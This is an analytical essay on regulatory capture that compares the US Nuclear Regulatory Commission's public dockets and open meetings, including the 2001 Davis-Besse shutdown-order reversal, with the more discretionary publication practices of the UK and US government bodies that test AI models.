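# Public dockets, open meetings and published findings as checks on regulatory capture: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and government testing of AI models

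## Regulatory capture and why a public record might check it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribery can cause it, but seldom does in the United States, where most of the research comes from. The usual causes are habit, friendship, dependence on the firm's own data, and the prospect of a later job in the industry. The favours may be small, such as issuing an order six months late or softening an inspector's original finding. A concession like this that leaves no public trace is a quiet accommodation.

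One proposed safeguard against regulatory capture is to make regulators work in the open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) largely does this, and anyone can see most of its documents, its commissioners' meetings and its inspection findings. The government bodies that test advanced AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), choose what to publish. Whether this difference matters depends on how capture happens and where an outsider with access to the records could hinder it.

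### Theories of capture

People suspected that regulators came to serve the industries they oversaw before there was a theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older, until it became "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it proves less than its admirers suppose, because it records one interested party's prediction and nothing that the commission did.

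The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Voters choose representatives every few years and on all questions at once, so few of them have reason to study the rules on oil or trucking, while oil and trucking firms have strong reason to study them closely. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents but gains little public support, because each favour would cost each person only a few dollars and the public does not notice who opposed it. Stigler thought that voters would have rejected the oil import quotas, which cost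 Americans $5 billion or more a year, in a direct and informed vote.

Stigler wrote that if a policy hurts each member of a large group only slightly, it will not be worth their while to find out and act on it. He added that this obstacle shrinks when information becomes easier for citizens to get, which supports the case for public files. But one of his own examples suggests that publication may not be enough. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. These limits were law, so anyone could have read them and guessed that they favored the railways.

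Stigler's theory explains little about what happens inside the agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper whose journal version is Laffont and Tirole (1991), models this with a firm, an agency and a legislature. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and the legislature cannot tell which because it sees only the final costs, which slack management can inflate. The agency sometimes finds out. It can then prove the truth to the legislature or pretend that it found nothing, but it cannot invent a result. Capture in this model is that pretence. If the agency keeps quiet about an efficient firm, the firm can gain by slacking and passing for an inefficient one, and it will share some of that gain with the agency.

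The payment may be money, but Laffont and Tirole thought other forms were more common, including future jobs, personal friendships, pressure through elected officials, and the industry's restraint in not criticising the agency's managers in public. Such favours are clumsy and sometimes risky, so each dollar's worth that reaches the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the waste. To keep the agency honest, the legislature must give it a reward for reporting that is at least the firm's gain divided by 1 + λ. Anything that makes favours more expensive to deliver therefore reduces the reward needed. The legislature can also reduce what the firm stands to gain, and the model predicts that it will.

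Carpenter and Moss define capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. They stress that it comes in degrees. Suppose a regulation brings benefits B at a cost K, and capture reduces the net benefit by C. In the simplest case, capture is weak while C is smaller than B − K, because the public is still better off with the regulation. Capture is strong once C is larger, and the public would then be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency. Carpenter and Moss think that some weak capture is nearly everywhere and that strong capture is rare. If they are right, it makes sense to look for ways to reduce C, and publicity is one candidate.

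By their standard of proof, showing that the industry benefited is not enough to establish capture. Someone who alleges it should also give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry acted, and meant to act, strongly enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. The last requirement is almost impossible to meet without some record of the dealings between the firm and the agency. Such a record can also clear an agency. The Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band was long a textbook case of capture by existing broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter report in the same book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, that research in the historical record found essentially no evidence for it, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the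 refusal.

All of these accounts assume that somebody in the agency yields. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a kind of capture that can happen even if officials resist it and firms are not trying to manipulate anyone. Wagner's argument starts with the US openness laws of the 1970s and the duty of agencies to consider whatever the public submits on a proposed rule. Nothing limits how much anyone may submit or requires them to make it easy to digest. Firms with large technical and legal staffs therefore send large volumes of letters, data, follow-up memoranda and petitions. Groups with little money cannot keep up and drop out, sometimes halfway through, which leaves the agency alone with one well-informed party that can also threaten to sue.

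### Capture by industry and control by government

A government can also distort a regulator's decisions. If a minister tells an agency to drop a case because the firm is a national champion, the result may look exactly like capture, but Carpenter and Moss's definition would not cover it unless the industry had prompted the minister. Moss and Carpenter cite two studies that show the difference. At the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, political appointees measurably changed what the regulators did, apart from any influence of the mining industry. The Minerals Management Service became notorious as the oil industry's rubber stamp after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, but it had also been under pro-industry pressure from voters and from legislators who had given it conflicting aims. The political theorist Samuel Bagg treats capture as a danger from both public and private sources.

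A public record can reveal pressure from both industry and government, since it can include a firm's letters as well as a ministry's instructions. But while a firm can only ask for secrecy, a government can often impose it, as the halt to CAISI's public reports in 2026 illustrates.

### How publicity could work

Publicity gives outsiders evidence, so a journalist or rival firm that suspects favouritism can look for the meeting, the draft and the changed wording without waiting for a leak. It also requires officials to give reasons, and there are some concessions they would not want to justify in writing. In US rulemaking, an agency that arbitrarily rejects the comments it receives may have to defend that decision in a court of appeals. Finally, publicity narrows the gap between well-organised groups and everyone else. The law professor Steven Croley, whose case studies Moss and Carpenter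 summarise, observed that regulated firms and legislators could monitor an agency even if it had no standard public procedure. Public-interest lawyers, reporters and watchdog groups gain most from having one.

Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, a companion to their capture paper, worked out what such watching could achieve. In their model, the agency announces the firm's costs at a hearing and sets the price accordingly. Consumers may then spend an amount E on an investigation. If they prove that the agency overstated the costs, a court corrects the price and the agency loses its income. Neither constant honesty nor constant cheating is stable, because consumers would stop investigating an agency they knew to be honest and start investigating one they knew to be cheating. The agency ends up cheating with a probability x at which consumers' expected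 gain from investigating equals what they spend: E = νΔx, where ν is the chance that the firm is efficient and Δ is what consumers gain from a correction. Halving the cost of an investigation therefore halves the rate of cheating.

The paper's second result is less favorable to openness, because it shows that public access does nothing unless readers have a stake in the information. Laffont and Tirole considered a case where the state pays the firm directly, so the consumer's price does not depend on the announcement. Consumers then have no reason to search, so none does, and the agency cheats whenever there is anything to hide.

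### A small model of exposure

A rougher version of the same idea is enough to compare a public regulator with a secretive one. Let an official consider a concession that is worth G to him, in goodwill or career prospects or a quieter life. Exposure would cost him L. The concession pays if

G > p × L,

where p is the chance of exposure, and

p = (chance it is documented) × (chance an outsider reads it) × (chance someone acts).

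Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. "Documented" means recorded where an outsider can access it, so a confidential memorandum does not count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concession has a 0.9 chance of leaving a trace in an open file, an outsider has a 0.1 chance of reading the relevant page, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone acts on what was read. Then p = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.027. If the penalty for exposure is 100 units, the official's expected penalty is 2.7, which is less than the benefit of a concession worth 10 units to him. If the chance of reading rises to 0.6, perhaps because a newspaper or a union employs somebody to follow the file, then p = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162. The expected penalty is now 16.2, which is more than the 10 units he gains.

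Secrecy lowers the chance that a concession is documented. If the paper could come out only through a leak or a lawsuit, and the chance of that were 0.01, p would be 0.0018 even with the diligent reader. Public vigilance could not make up for the missing record, because even if every leaked page found a reader and every reading led to action, p could not exceed 0.01 and the 10-unit concession would still be worthwhile. But an agency that already documents nine in ten concessions gains very little by documenting the tenth, and far more if somebody reads the other nine.

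The three chances in the model are not independent. An official who knows that people read the file may move awkward conversations to the telephone, so closer reading of the file can lead to worse documentation. The model also assumes that the official knows he is doing a favour. Moss and Carpenter discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators have absorbed the industry's outlook so thoroughly that they believe its agenda is the public's. These regulators don't fear exposure because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. For them, publicity is useful because it requires them to give reasons, which someone with a different outlook can then dispute.

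There is some evidence on how likely someone is to act. Mine-safety regulators enforce more strictly after widely reported disasters. After the press covered the contamination at Love Canal, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, despite strong objections from the chemical industry. But these were catastrophes, or close to it, and a softened finding is rarely that serious. Courts are a weaker safeguard than their reputation suggests. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that they reviewed 8% of 90 air-toxics rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

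### The objection that industry does the reading

The people who read a regulator's files most closely work for the firms it regulates. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the EPA's air-toxics standards for over 100 industries. Before the agency published a proposed rule, industry had an average of 84 informal communications with it, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Industry then wrote about 81% of the formal comments and public interest groups wrote 4%, and the changes that followed favoured industry by four to one. Wagner and colleagues note that an agency generally has no duty to log contacts made before a proposal, so much of the work was done before the public record began.

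Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* concludes that strict procedure discourages capture only indirectly, and the version published by the Niskanen Center adds that it can make capture worse. Reiss (2014) argues that industry often has information that nobody else has and shares it more readily with a regulator on friendly terms. A firm that expects every exchange to appear in public may say less. This should be a greater concern for a tester that depends on the firm's consent than for a regulator that can demand documents.

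The figures are damaging, but they do not prove accommodation, since some of those changes may have corrected real mistakes. They also concern the writing of general rules, which is slow and technical and gives an advantage to whoever submits the most material. A finding about one reactor or one AI model is shorter, and a single competent reader can use it. The objection does not support secrecy in such a case either, because a firm that received a favour already knows about it, and closing the file would only keep the information from everyone else. The EPA study does undermine confidence that publication by itself brings readers.

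### Five layers of disclosure

A regulator or tester is never simply open or closed. It can publish or withhold five different things:

1. the rules of review: what it examines, by what method, and what result would count as a failure;
2. the contacts with the firm: letters, meetings, calls and exchanged drafts;
3. the findings;
4. the decision with its reasons, or the advice, if the body has no power to decide;
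5. the test materials, such as the questions put to an AI model or the attacks tried on it.

The NRC keeps much of this in a docket, the numbered official file of a licence, case or rule, which holds the submissions, questions, answers and decisions.

Each layer of the record helps readers check the others. If a body publishes findings but no record of its contacts, readers cannot tell whether a mild finding was once harsher. Without rules fixed beforehand, they cannot tell whether the mild finding was justified. If a decision is published without findings, they cannot check the reasons for it. Test materials are the hardest to release because a list of attacks that worked is useful to attackers, but another laboratory would need them to repeat the test.

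### The NRC, AISI and CAISI

The NRC is an independent US agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and regulates the use of radioactive materials. It is led by up to five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress created the NRC in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC can refuse a licence, fine a licensee (a company that holds a licence, here usually a reactor operator) and order a reactor to shut down.

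AISI belongs to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It studies what advanced models can do and how their safeguards fail. Some of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. AISI is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release, and it relies on developers for access to their models.

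CAISI does similar work for the US Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It also tests models by agreement with the companies that make them and cannot forbid a release.

So only the NRC can withhold a licence or delay an order. AISI or CAISI could favour a developer by softening a finding, delaying a report or staying silent. A reader who found evidence of this would have to take it to a minister, a legislature or the developer's customers, because neither body can issue orders.

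## The NRC's public docket: what goes in and what stays out

Every US power reactor has a docket number. Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, is number 50-346, and the public can read most of the formal correspondence between its owners and the NRC under that number. An outsider can follow a decision about the plant from the company's first letter to the NRC's last. Anything the two sides settled without writing it down is much harder to follow, including the most important step in a 2001 decision about Davis-Besse.

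### From reading rooms to ADAMS

Until 1999 the NRC kept its public file on paper and microfiche. A Public Document Room in Washington held the main set, and the agency paid for 86 smaller local rooms near nuclear sites, mostly in libraries. Of these, 72 served power reactors. In *Electronic Availability of NRC Public Records* (1999), the NRC announced that it would stop funding the local rooms and put new documents online in ADAMS, its Agencywide Documents Access and Management System, which opened to the public that November. It cited a tight budget and wider access, and added that many of the local rooms had few users.

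The plan drew ten comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the saving. Another commenter suggested making sure the new system worked before abandoning the old one. The NRC replied that the old index would stop working in 2000 and was too expensive to maintain. Sixty-four of the libraries wanted to keep their collections. But the NRC did not plan to load older papers into ADAMS routinely, so a plant built in the 1970s has an easily searchable file only for the later part of its life.

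### One amendment, from letter to decision

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how the plant may run. For example, a licensee that must test a backup pump every month needs a licence amendment to test it every three months instead.

A company that wants to change its licence starts by sending the NRC a letter, signed under oath or affirmation, that describes the change, argues that it is safe and attaches the altered licence pages. The company must also analyse whether the change involves a "significant hazards consideration", which means a significant increase in the chance or consequences of an accident already studied, the possibility of a new kind of accident, or a significant loss of safety margin. The letter goes into the docket. Staff then take about 25 working days to check that the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't,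 the company can supply what is missing or withdraw.

Next, the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its provisional view on the hazards question. Anyone may comment on that view within 30 days. Anyone whose interests the amendment could affect has 60 days to ask for a hearing before a panel of administrative judges. The petitioner must show a personal stake, usually by living near the plant, and make at least one specific claim, supported by facts or expert opinion, that the application is wrong on a point that matters.

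The sixty-day deadline often passes before the staff have sent their own questions, so the petitioner has to find the flaw in the company's letter without knowing what the NRC's engineers doubt, which would be the best guide. The petitioner can file a late claim if it rests on new information. If the staff conclude that the change raises no significant hazards, the NRC can issue the amendment before holding the hearing.

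In 2004 the NRC abolished formal on-the-record hearings in most reactor licensing cases. The consumer group Public Citizen and the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service challenged the new rules in court and lost, although the judges wrote that the rules "may approach the outer bounds of what is permissible". The NRC can now limit how far people contesting a license can demand documents and cross-examine witnesses, which makes them more dependent on the public file.

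Meanwhile the staff review the request. If the letter leaves a gap, they send a request for additional information, and both the question and the answer go into the docket. Staff often send the company a draft first and discuss it by telephone. This saves weeks when a question is unclear or the answer is already on file, but it also means a hard question can be made easier before it becomes public.

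The review ends with a safety evaluation, which gives the staff's reasons and must be based on docketed information. The NRC publishes it with the amendment, leaving out any trade secrets. Refusals are uncommon, partly because a company that expects a refusal can withdraw its request.

This sequence may change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the agency's most consequential in a generation.

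### How a company keeps a document out

Under 10 CFR 2.390, the NRC publishes its final records, including its correspondence with licensees about their licences, unless they fall into one of nine categories that match the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A licensee that wants part of a submission withheld must apply under the same section. Most disputes concern trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Security information has its own labels and rules.

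A company that wants the NRC to withhold sensitive material must ask when it submits the document. It marks the first page and every page that contains the material, and writes the reason for withholding it beside the material. The NRC has no duty to look for sensitive material in an unmarked document and may publish it.

A request to withhold information must come with a sworn affidavit, signed by an officer or senior manager who has reviewed the information. The signer must identify each passage to be withheld, give the legal basis for withholding it and state specifically what harm publication would do. If the information belongs to another firm, such as a fuel supplier, that firm must swear the affidavit.

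The NRC then decides whether the information is proprietary. It considers whether the owner has kept it confidential, whether firms customarily keep such information confidential and have a rational basis for doing so, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is already public. The NRC does not ask for the rational basis when a company volunteers the information.

Even when material passes that test, the NRC must weigh the harm to the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the reasons for the agency's decision and the effects it will have. So it may publish a trade secret if people need it to understand a decision. If it withholds the material, it can let the parties to a hearing read it under a protective order.

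If the NRC refuses a request to withhold a document, it gives the company its reasons and sets a date, a reasonable time ahead, for making the document public. The company cannot always prevent publication by withdrawing the document from consideration and asking for its return, because the NRC will keep anything that formed part of the basis for an official decision or that someone has already requested under FOIA.

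The balancing test is the strongest part of the rule on paper, but the NRC hardly uses it. In *Availability of Official Records* (2003), the notice that revised the procedure, the agency defended its power to publish over a company's objection and stressed that it had "rarely, if ever" done so. It preferred to negotiate a version with the sensitive passages removed. The redacted version may be enough for most readers, who can follow an argument about a cooling pump without the manufacturer's test data. But a company that asks to withhold too much risks little more than having to negotiate.

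The NRC received six comments on that rule, five of them from nuclear vendors, a generating company and trade groups. Some commenters wanted a "presubmission" stage in which the NRC would look at a document before it counted as an agency record, so that the company could take it back if the NRC declined to keep it secret. The NRC refused because it thought a court would treat the arrangement as a way around FOIA.

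### Private contacts and the Freedom of Information Act

Another rule, 10 CFR 2.347, bars interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits of a contested case with the commissioners, their personal staff or the judges once the NRC has issued a notice of hearing or people know that one is coming. If outsiders write or speak to an official anyway, the official must put the letter, or a memorandum of the conversation, on the public record. A party that knowingly broke the rule may have to show why it should not lose its case. The rule allows questions about a case's status and discussion of general policy.

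The ban protects the people who judge a dispute. Engineers reviewing an application can still talk to the company, as they almost have to, and the ban never takes effect if nobody requests a hearing, as is usual with amendments. For ordinary contacts, the NRC relies on internal instructions. *Staff Guidance on the Disposition of Industry Documents Received Through Nonroutine Channels* (Taylor, 1993) requires that industry papers staff receive through unusual channels, and any NRC reply, go to the Public Document Room unless they contain sensitive material.

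The NRC's *Release of Information to the Public* (1999), the later version of the same directive, bars staff from showing a licensee a draft document without a senior official's approval. Inspectors may not hand over their notes or draft reports except for urgent safety or security reasons. Office directors must keep a written record of the drafts they release, except for material produced while preparing an inspection or enforcement document, which is where one would look for a softened finding. Staff also need no prior approval for "necessary communications" with licensees, which include talks about initial technical findings and inspection results.

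FOIA lets anyone request an agency's records, including e-mails and drafts that nobody put in a docket, subject to nine exemptions. An agency may withhold its internal deliberations but does not have to. In March 2003, for instance, the NRC (2003) released e-mails and a draft from that January, written while its chairman was preparing a reply to criticism over Davis-Besse, and placed them in ADAMS. FOIA's weakness is that someone must first suspect that there are records worth requesting.

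### What never reaches the docket

NRC reviewers often audit a company's working papers, such as calculations and test reports. They used to travel to the company's offices, but many now read the papers in an online portal that the company controls. The NRC normally dockets an audit plan and summary, while the papers stay with the company. Staff who need a paper to justify a safety conclusion must ask the company to submit it formally. This rule doesn't cover a paper that persuades a reviewer to drop a question. The safety evaluation then doesn't mention the question, so readers can't check whether the reviewer was right to drop it.

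FOIA may not give the public access to documents on a company's portal either. The NRC explained in its 2003 notice that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request. A calculation that an NRC engineer reads on the company's server and never copies is probably not an agency record. The portal therefore gives companies much of what they wanted from presubmission review, but NRC staff have a good reason to use it, because reading a thousand pages there is quicker than exchanging letters about them.

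Company executives also visit senior NRC officials informally, in what the agency calls drop-in visits. These are supposed to cover general matters and avoid pending decisions. The public cannot attend and usually has no minutes to read.

The number of documents also makes important ones hard to find. The NRC releases several hundred each work day. If the number is 300 and a reader spends five minutes on each, a day's output takes 25 hours to read. Few people outside the industry are paid to follow even one plant. Searching by docket number helps readers who already know which plant to worry about.

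The worst gap is the concession that creates no document. If a manager decides not to ask a question or draft an order, the file looks the same as if no one had thought of it.

### The order that the NRC did not issue

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor, cooled by water that contains boric acid. The acid helps control the nuclear reaction, but it corrodes carbon steel. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was about six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining to keep the water off it. Tubes called nozzles carry the control rods through the head.

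In early 2001 operators at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, found cracks running around the circumference of some nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could eject the nozzle and open a hole in the cooling system. On August 3 the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the operators of the 69 US reactors of this kind. Operators of the reactors most at risk were to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

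The inspection deadline had little to do with physics. Staff told investigators from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General that the date was practical, because reactors had to shut down for inspection and the specialised equipment was scarce (*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, 2002). By mid-November, the operators of eleven of the twelve high-risk reactors had inspected them, agreed to do so by the deadline or, in one case, obtained a 19-day extension.

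Davis-Besse was the twelfth. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop on March 30, 2002 to inspect for cracks, and cited past inspections to justify the delay. NRC staff found the photographs from those inspections too poor to support this. Inspections at all six other reactors of the same make had found cracks. On November 19, 2001, the NRC wrote to FirstEnergy that there was "a more than reasonable likelihood" of cracks at Davis-Besse as well.

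By then the staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. The director of the NRC's reactor office wrote on November 16 that running beyond that date without an inspection was unacceptable. The agency's lawyers had no objection. On November 21 the draft went to the commissioners, with a note that the staff planned to wait at least five business days before issuing it.

The reversal took about two days. On or about November 27, a senior manager, on the director's instructions, called FirstEnergy's president, told him that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could offer to make it unnecessary. The company sent a list that afternoon, offering to shut down the reactor on February 16, six weeks earlier than planned, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, postpone some maintenance on safety systems, and provide a dedicated operator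 for emergencies. It presented the offer at a public meeting on November 28.

Then 12 to 16 NRC staff met in private and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to issue the order rather than accept the offer. In the second, everyone agreed that a nozzle was not likely to fail before February 16. The director spoke to the three dissenters the next day, and they told him that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. He dropped the order. At a November 30 briefing for the commissioners' assistants, staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles for such decisions.

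FirstEnergy shut the reactor down as agreed and found cracks in five nozzles. During repairs in March 2002 it also found a hole in the head beside one of these nozzles, about five inches long and up to five inches wide. Leaking acid had eaten through all six inches of the carbon steel there. Only the lining, three-eighths of an inch thick at most, held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge.

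### What the investigators concluded

The Inspector General reported on December 30, 2002 that the decision to let the plant keep running was "driven in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC seemed to have required absolute proof of a danger, an unreasonably high standard, when the law allowed it to act if it merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The director told investigators he had never been prepared to order a shutdown because he thought he lacked a legal basis. Nobody else they interviewed recalled any such doubt. FirstEnergy's president said the plant would have shut down voluntarily after a telephone call.

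The investigators found no list of who attended the private meeting, no record of the votes and no written analysis of FirstEnergy's offer. The NRC had promised the company a written safety rationale in December 2001. It sent one a year later, four weeks before the Inspector General's report, and called the delay an oversight.

The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), called four of the five conclusions "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and conceded only that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure that both sides understood the offer. He had some good arguments. The bulletin had always allowed a company to justify a later date. The cracks FirstEnergy found were within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. The hole therefore does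 not prove that the staff had misjudged the cracks. But an inspection in December would have found the hole some weeks earlier, and the staff had wanted one because they did not know the condition of the head.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the process "lacks credibility". The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance for licence amendments but did not follow the amendment procedure. That procedure would have included a public notice, a chance to ask for a hearing and a safety evaluation before the decision. The NRC's evaluation came a year after the decision. One NRC official described the measures that FirstEnergy offered as "window dressing". Staff had thought the dedicated operator was the most valuable of these measures, but the operator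 turned out to be an employee who would keep his other duties.

The GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the Inspector General on motive, and could not say whether the decision had been reasonable. This is a poor result for everyone, including the staff, who may have made an honest engineering judgement but had no way to prove it.

The two agencies also disagreed on the numbers. The GAO reconstructed the NRC's risk estimate by multiplying the yearly chance that a nozzle would fail, about 1 in 50, by the chance that the failure would damage the core, about 1 in 370. That gives 1 in 18,500 a year, a higher risk than the NRC generally accepts. The NRC (2004) replied that its figure had been ten times lower, or 1 in 200,000. NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, written in July 2002 by Paul Gunter of NIRS and David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, reproduced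 a slide from the briefing of November 30, 2001. The slide gave a range of roughly 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700, before counting FirstEnergy's measures. Both later figures fall within that range, so the slide does not show which agency was right.

### What the docket prevented and what it revealed

The docket did not prevent the concession. A regular reader of docket 50-346 would have learned that the NRC expected cracks at Davis-Besse, and could have heard FirstEnergy's offer at the public meeting on November 28. The votes that followed were private, and the NRC dropped the order the next day.

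The records were very useful afterwards. Gunter and Lochbaum used internal memoranda and e-mails to reconstruct the affair less than five months after FirstEnergy found the hole, before either official investigation had reported. Lochbaum cited the NRC's paper trail in Ideastream's radio report *Regulating the NRC* (2002), and an NRC official had to answer him in public. The official said the bulletin's deadline had never been a requirement.

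They could do this because the staff had written down their case for the shutdown, in a draft order with signatures from half a dozen offices, but almost nothing about why they abandoned it. If the managers had decided in October not to draft an order, there would have been no such contrast to reveal the concession. An earlier concession nearly went unnoticed. According to the timeline that Gunter and Lochbaum compiled, managers decided on October 31 to make the shutdown orders effective on December 31 instead of immediately. One manager explained in an e-mail that it would "clearly be punitive" to make a plant sit idle while it waited for inspection equipment. Gunter and Lochbaum considered the delay the fundamental mistake, because after it the staff could not explain why January 5 was more dangerous than December 31.

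In the model given earlier, the draft order had a high chance of leaving a trace. The votes had almost no chance, so more readers would have helped little with them. The process for handling the bulletin lacked a duty to write down the reasons before the decision took effect, which the amendment procedure imposes. Meserve ordered the staff to prevent such oversights in future, but the NRC rejected the GAO's recommendation that it write guidance for shutdown decisions.

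Nobody can count the concessions that the docket has prevented, because an official who decides against one leaves no trace of it. Davis-Besse shows only that the prospect of later exposure did not change this decision, perhaps because the NRC managers did not think they were doing the company a favour. They had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees, and the director argued that it was proper to consider a company's costs as long as the plant stayed safe.

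The file also lacked information that the company held. In February 2007 the NRC learned from its inspectors at the plant that FirstEnergy had commissioned an analysis of the damage for an insurance arbitration. The consultants concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much less time than the company had estimated in its earlier reports to the NRC.

### Reactors outside the docket

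A company can now build a reactor without an NRC docket. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal that each sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. Commercial designs would ordinarily go to the NRC. NPR (2025) reported that the NRC was only consulting on the department's Reactor Pilot Program, although it lent about a dozen experts.

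The department regulates its reactors partly through federal regulations, which it can change only after public notice and comment, and partly through internal orders, which it can change without either. It had historically published the orders anyway. In 2025 officials rewrote them for the new programme and shared them with the companies but not with the public. Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders for NPR, the US public radio network, and reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that over 750 pages had been cut, about two-thirds of the total. Seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages were reduced to a single 23-page order. A ban on discharging radioactive material into sanitary sewers, with limited exceptions, became advice that such discharges "should be avoided".

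Not all of this is accommodation. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, told Brumfiel that one of the deleted principles, which requires operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, deserved reconsideration. But she also called the new orders clearly looser and said she would have wanted a public discussion of them. The department said its approach would speed up review while maintaining safety. Each company also had a "concierge team" whose members reported directly to the energy secretary, under a memorandum that was not public either.

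NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported in late February, about a month after the first story, that the department had posted the orders on a website of its Idaho office and had told NPR so in response to a FOIA request. The department said it had shared early copies with the companies to develop the rules, but the copies NPR saw in January had "Approved" on their covers. A reporter and a FOIA request made the rules public, but only after reviewers had begun to use them.

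The Department of Energy says it met the president's goal on July 1, 2026. A fourth reactor started a chain reaction three days later. The NRC's docket rules did not apply to these reviews, so the department did not have to keep a numbered public file of the companies' submissions and its reviewers' questions, or give neighbours 60 days to request a hearing. NPR (2026) also reported a move to exclude advanced reactors from environmental reviews, which normally produce public documents.

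Some of this work will reach the NRC later. On October 22, 2026, it finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data and analyses from the Energy Department's reactors and similar military projects. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC received 136 comment submissions on the proposal, and applicants must still show that they meet its requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. Those applications will go into a docket, but the reviewers' dealings with the companies while the test reactors were being approved will be there only if somebody submits them.

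## Open commission meetings and their limits

A docket holds what a company and the NRC's staff write to each other. The five commissioners above the staff make the agency's rules, decide appeals in licensing disputes and can overrule the staff. A separate law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, governs how they talk among themselves. Congress passed it in 1976, after Vietnam and Watergate, and it requires agencies headed by several members to meet in public unless one of ten exemptions applies. An agency with a single head, such as CAISI, has no such meetings.

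### What the commissioners must do in public

The NRC applies the law through Subpart C of 10 CFR Part 9. A discussion counts as a meeting only if it includes a quorum of three commissioners and is specific enough that each is likely to form "reasonably firm positions" on a matter before the agency or likely to come before it. Two commissioners can therefore discuss anything in private, and all five can talk privately if they keep the discussion general.

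The Commission's Secretary must announce the time, place and subject of a meeting at least a week ahead. The commissioners can give less notice by a recorded majority vote if they find that speed matters more. At an open meeting the public may watch and make sound recordings but has no right to speak. Under the NRC's *General provisions*, the meeting is not part of the record of decision, and nobody may cite a commissioner's remarks, such as a doubt about a plant, in a licensing case without the Commission's permission.

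The commissioners may close a meeting, or part of one, if opening it would probably reveal any of these:

1. properly classified information on defence or foreign policy;
2. matters that concern only internal personnel rules and practices;
3. information that another statute keeps secret;
4. trade secrets and confidential commercial information;
5. an accusation of a crime, a civil penalty, the revocation of a licence or a formal censure;
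6. personal details whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy without good reason;
7. certain records of law-enforcement investigations;
8. reports on the supervision of banks, which the NRC leaves out of its own rule;
9. information whose early release would significantly frustrate a proposed action;
10. the agency's subpoenas, lawsuits and formal adjudications.

Exemption 5 matters most for regulatory capture because it lets commissioners decide against a fine in private, though it also protects companies from public accusations that may turn out to be unfounded.

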